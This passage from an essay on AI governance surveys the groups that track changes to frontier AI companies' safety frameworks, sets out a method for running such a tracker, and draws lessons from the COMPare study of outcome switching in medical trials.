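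The Midas Project was still active in September 2026, when it accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, calls for each new model to get a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. It did publish assessments under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project argues that these don't cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It may have assigned the tiers internally, but outsiders can see only that it didn't publish them. The Midas Project found this gap by comparing what the framework promised with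 what OpenAI published when it released the models. Comparing two editions of the framework would not have revealed it.

METR maintains a list of published frameworks, and its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* page has also named Seoul signatories that had not published one. METR hopes that easy access to the frameworks will encourage comparison and criticism, but it leaves that work to readers.

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve AI companies' frameworks by looking for nine elements in each. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine frameworks and for halting development in eight. Such a count can't show that a company has weakened its promise. Google DeepMind is among the eight, although it had made a hold on development optional ten months earlier. Anthropic is also among them, based on version 2.2 of its RSP, which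 it replaced less than three months later.

AI Lab Watch, which scored companies on the safety measures they had taken, was largely the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. On the project's blog, he judged OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite better than the old text but "totally inadequate". He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025 and said he might return to it or hand it over.

SaferAI rates companies' risk management. Its stated aim, quoted in beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*, is to improve those practices and make private developers more accountable. In 2025, SaferAI gave its highest score, 35%, to Anthropic and rated no company better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. A lower score suggests that something has changed but doesn't show which sentence changed. Applying the 65 weighted criteria used by Stelling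 and colleagues to every new edition would allow a finer comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes out twice a year and is meant to put reputational pressure on companies. For the summer edition, seven volunteer experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, four of them about safety frameworks. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. This is useful evidence about Meta, whose later revisions are poorly documented. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cited the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

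The grades hardly reflected this retreat. Anthropic received a C+, the same as in December 2025, before it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Meta rose from a D to a D+, while OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C. The index covers much more than frameworks, and Anthropic may have improved in other areas, but its grade alone didn't show the largest revision in the RSP's history.

| Watcher | What it publishes | Does it compare successive versions? | Latest known activity |
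|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Policy changes and alleged violations | Yes | September 2026 |
| METR | A list of frameworks, and the *Common Elements* comparison between companies | No, but its list helps readers find the texts | December 2025 (*Common Elements*) |
| AI Lab Watch | Scorecard and blog posts | Occasionally, on the blog | Stopped in September 2025 |
| SaferAI | Risk-management scores | Only through changes in scores | 2025 |
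| Future of Life Institute | Grades and written findings | Briefly, in the findings | July 2026 |

Detailed comparisons often come from one-off articles, such as Williams and Freund's on version 3.0. Such articles appear only when someone decides a revision is worth writing about, so small edits are likely to go unnoticed.

It is hard to tell who pays for this work. The Midas Project, METR and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits, but that doesn't show where their money comes from. Gallagher doesn't say who funds Watchtower, and SaferAI's funding is also unclear. A tracker should name its funders, because a company accused of weakening a promise will probably ask who they are. Anthropic's rule that outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company would suit trackers too.

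### How to run a tracker

Software can do much of the routine work. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab, or ASML (2026), announced a Transparency Hub in March that automatically detects and downloads updated company policies. Users can search past editions and compare documents from different platforms. It is unclear whether the hub covers AI safety frameworks, but a tracker for them could work in much the same way:

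1. List every document in which the developer makes safety promises. Besides the framework, this includes the changelog, any separate framework for legal compliance, risk reports, system cards and blog posts about safety practices.
2. Save each document every day. Keep the original file, the extracted text and the time of capture, and send a copy to an independent web archive.
3. Compare the new text with the last saved copy by machine, ignoring line breaks, page numbers and fonts.
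4. Have someone list the situations in which each text requires a pause, safeguard or review, and decide whether the change is a weakening, a strengthening, a clarification or mixed. A second person should do the same before seeing the first person's answer.
5. Send both passages to the company and ask why it made the change. Five working days is a reasonable deadline for an ordinary edit.
6. Publish the passages, the dates, the judgement and the company's reply. Correct mistakes on the same page.
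7. Check again after 30 days, when California requires a justification for any material change, and when the developer next releases a model.

Daily copies are worth the small extra effort. A tracker that checked monthly might have found version 2.2 of the RSP three weeks after Claude Opus 4 launched, while one that checked daily would have left about a week for objections before the launch.

Following up matters because companies also promise to fix their frameworks later. OpenAI promised a clarification in February 2026 and apparently had still not provided it, but a reader would not learn this from the Preparedness Framework's own page.

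### Where trackers fail

Moved pages are the simplest problem. When a company redesigns its website, the old address may lead to an error, a general safety page or an outdated file. Monitoring software may then report that the company deleted its whole policy or, worse, that nothing has changed. A missing or unusually short page should trigger a manual check, and someone should regularly search the company's site for newer editions at other addresses.

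Commitments scattered across several documents are harder to track. OpenAI published its view that frontier training should happen without live internet access in a blog post, and its narrower reading of the misalignment safeguards in a system card. A tracker that watched only the Preparedness Framework would have recorded no change since April 2025. Trackers should keep a list of individual promises, with the source and date of each, and check every new document against it. The list also makes a complete rewrite easier to judge, because a machine comparison of the old and new versions will mark almost every line as new.

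*Building tos.watch*, an account of a tool that monitors terms of service, gives false alarms from formatting changes as one reason why tracking policies is hard. If a company changes its template, the software may flag every paragraph, and people who receive many false alerts will start to skim them.

Automatic ratings can help staff decide what to read first. *Terms of Service Tracker* (eric-mc2) describes a program that saves policies, compares them and rates the significance of each change. But a low rating is a poor reason to skip a change. For example, a program that rated changes by length would have ranked the footnote in version 2.2 near the bottom.

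### A test from medicine

There seems to be no study of whether tracking AI policies changes what companies do. The closest test comes from medicine. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers should register the outcomes they plan to measure, such as deaths within a year. If they switch to other outcomes without saying so, they can choose the ones that make a treatment look good. The main reporting guidelines, CONSORT, allow researchers to change outcomes as long as they declare the change and give reasons. A good revision procedure for a pause commitment has a similar rule.

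*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. CONSORT listed all five journals as endorsing its guidelines. For each of the 67 trials, one researcher compared the published outcomes with a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. A second researcher verified the comparison, and a senior academic then repeated it. If the authors had declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

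When the team found undeclared changes, it sent the journal a standard correction letter, generally within two weeks of publication. The letters described the discrepancies without speculating about motives or harm to patients. The team tracked the letters for 12 months. It also posted its data online so that authors and editors could challenge any entry.

It found discrepancies in 58 trials, or 87%. Many of these concerned secondary outcomes, and only 19% of trials failed to report a main outcome specified in advance. On average, each published report also contained 5.4 new outcomes that the authors had not declared as new. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, or 40%.

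| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish the letters it accepted. The *British Medical Journal* formally corrected one trial report, and *Annals* corrected a statement about data sharing in another. The journals issued no other formal corrections for the 58 trials.

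COMPare is good evidence that outsiders can do this kind of checking accurately. Authors and editors had strong reasons to look for mistakes in the data, yet the team learned of only two errors in 756 recorded discrepancies. The evidence that checking improves behaviour is much weaker, because the team had no comparison group and didn't measure whether later trials were better. *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication in April 2016, but it told journalists that it had planned this before COMPare raised concerns. The team had hoped to continue after the first six weeks but gave up because the workload was high and journals had rejected most of its letters.

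In a companion paper, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) examined how 20 teams of trial researchers replied to the published letters. Nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. Some researchers wrote that they had not meant to manipulate their findings, or that the discrepancies didn't matter because the main results were unlikely to change. An AI developer could similarly answer that a looser rule was well intended and left the risk much the same. Both claims might be true, but they don't explain why the developer didn't disclose the change. Trackers should therefore report an undeclared change as a fact, separately from their view of whether the new rule is worse.

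Unlike the COMPare team, a policy tracker can publish its findings without an editor's permission. It also has far fewer documents to check. COMPare spent between one and seven hours on each trial. If twelve developers each revised their frameworks three times a year, seven hours per revision would come to about 250 hours a year. Complete rewrites and scattered documents would add to that, but one person could probably do the core work part-time. But AI has no shared reporting standard like CONSORT, so a tracker mostly has to check each company against its own wording.

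The record so far in AI is mixed. Readers' complaints led Anthropic to clarify its R&D threshold in version 3.1, but OpenAI has not corrected the 2025 changelog that omitted its fine-tuning tests. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time, which suggests that they cared about the grades. Anthropic, one of the five, removed its unilateral pause commitment less than three months later. Nobody knows what these companies would have done without outside scrutiny, so these cases are weak evidence about whether reputational pressure works.

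### Whether shaming discourages precise promises

A website that lists broken promises may lead companies to make fewer promises, or vaguer ones. A company that makes ten demanding commitments and keeps eight is probably more careful than one that makes none, but only the first can appear on a list of breaches. Watchtower had a strong case against xAI because it had published a number, whereas Google's vaguer wording left more room for argument. The fines under SB 53 create a similar incentive.

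Trackers can reduce this problem by starting from a list of promises every developer ought to make. For each one, they would record whether a company has not made it, has made it or has kept it, so that a promise counts for more than silence. They should add a category for withdrawn promises and note whether the company gave notice and reasons. A company that openly retires a commitment after 30 days' notice should then look better than one that quietly drops it, and neither should look worse than a company that never promised anything.

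The Future of Life Institute's index already avoids rewarding companies that stay silent. It gave failing grades to Mistral and DeepSeek, which its reviewers urged to publish full safety frameworks, and ranked Anthropic first even though Anthropic had abandoned its central promise. But this way of grading is also why Anthropic's revision didn't show in its grade. A tracker should report how strong a company's commitments are separately from whether they are getting stronger or weaker, because a single score can hide either.

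Another objection is that most commitments are so vague that a company could keep all of them and still be dangerous. This is a good reason not to treat a clean record as proof of safety, but it is a weaker objection to tracking revisions. A company that replaces "will pause" with "may pause" is less likely to breach its commitment, so it will look better on a list of breaches. A record of revisions will show that it weakened the promise.

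### What staff can report

Comparing saved pages can't show how a company applies its rules or why it changed them. If staff at the invented developer reinterpreted "criminal groups", the published wording would stay the same, but an employee who knew of the decision could report it. The employee might also know whether the executives had seen the biology result before they proposed a higher threshold. This order of events is some of the best evidence of whether a revision was justified or just convenient, but outsiders can rarely establish it from published documents.

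Staff may also know that the company postponed a test until a safeguard was ready, or removed more from the reviewers' copy of a report than secrecy required. They may see drafts of a revision months before the public does, as Anthropic's staff did with version 3.0.

Anthropic's board receives quarterly updates on possible noncompliance, but the RSP doesn't require the company to publish them, so outsiders have difficulty getting this information. A developer could publish the number of noncompliance reports staff made each quarter and the clauses they concerned without identifying anyone. A quarter with no reports would be only weak evidence of compliance, since staff might not trust the reporting channel.

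Outside groups can at least examine whether reporting channels are usable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) included a company survey with 16 questions about whistleblowing, compared with three about internal deployments. In the summer 2026 edition, the institute found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonably good but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company. A revision clause should state that no such agreement prevents staff from reporting a change in how the company applies its framework.

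An employee who gives information to a tracker may have misunderstood a decision or may hold a grudge, and even a short quotation can reveal who supplied it. The tracker should ask which clause, model and date the report concerns, then look for published evidence, such as a system card that omits a test. It can ask the company about that evidence without mentioning the employee. If there is none, the tracker should usually wait for a second source before publishing an accusation.
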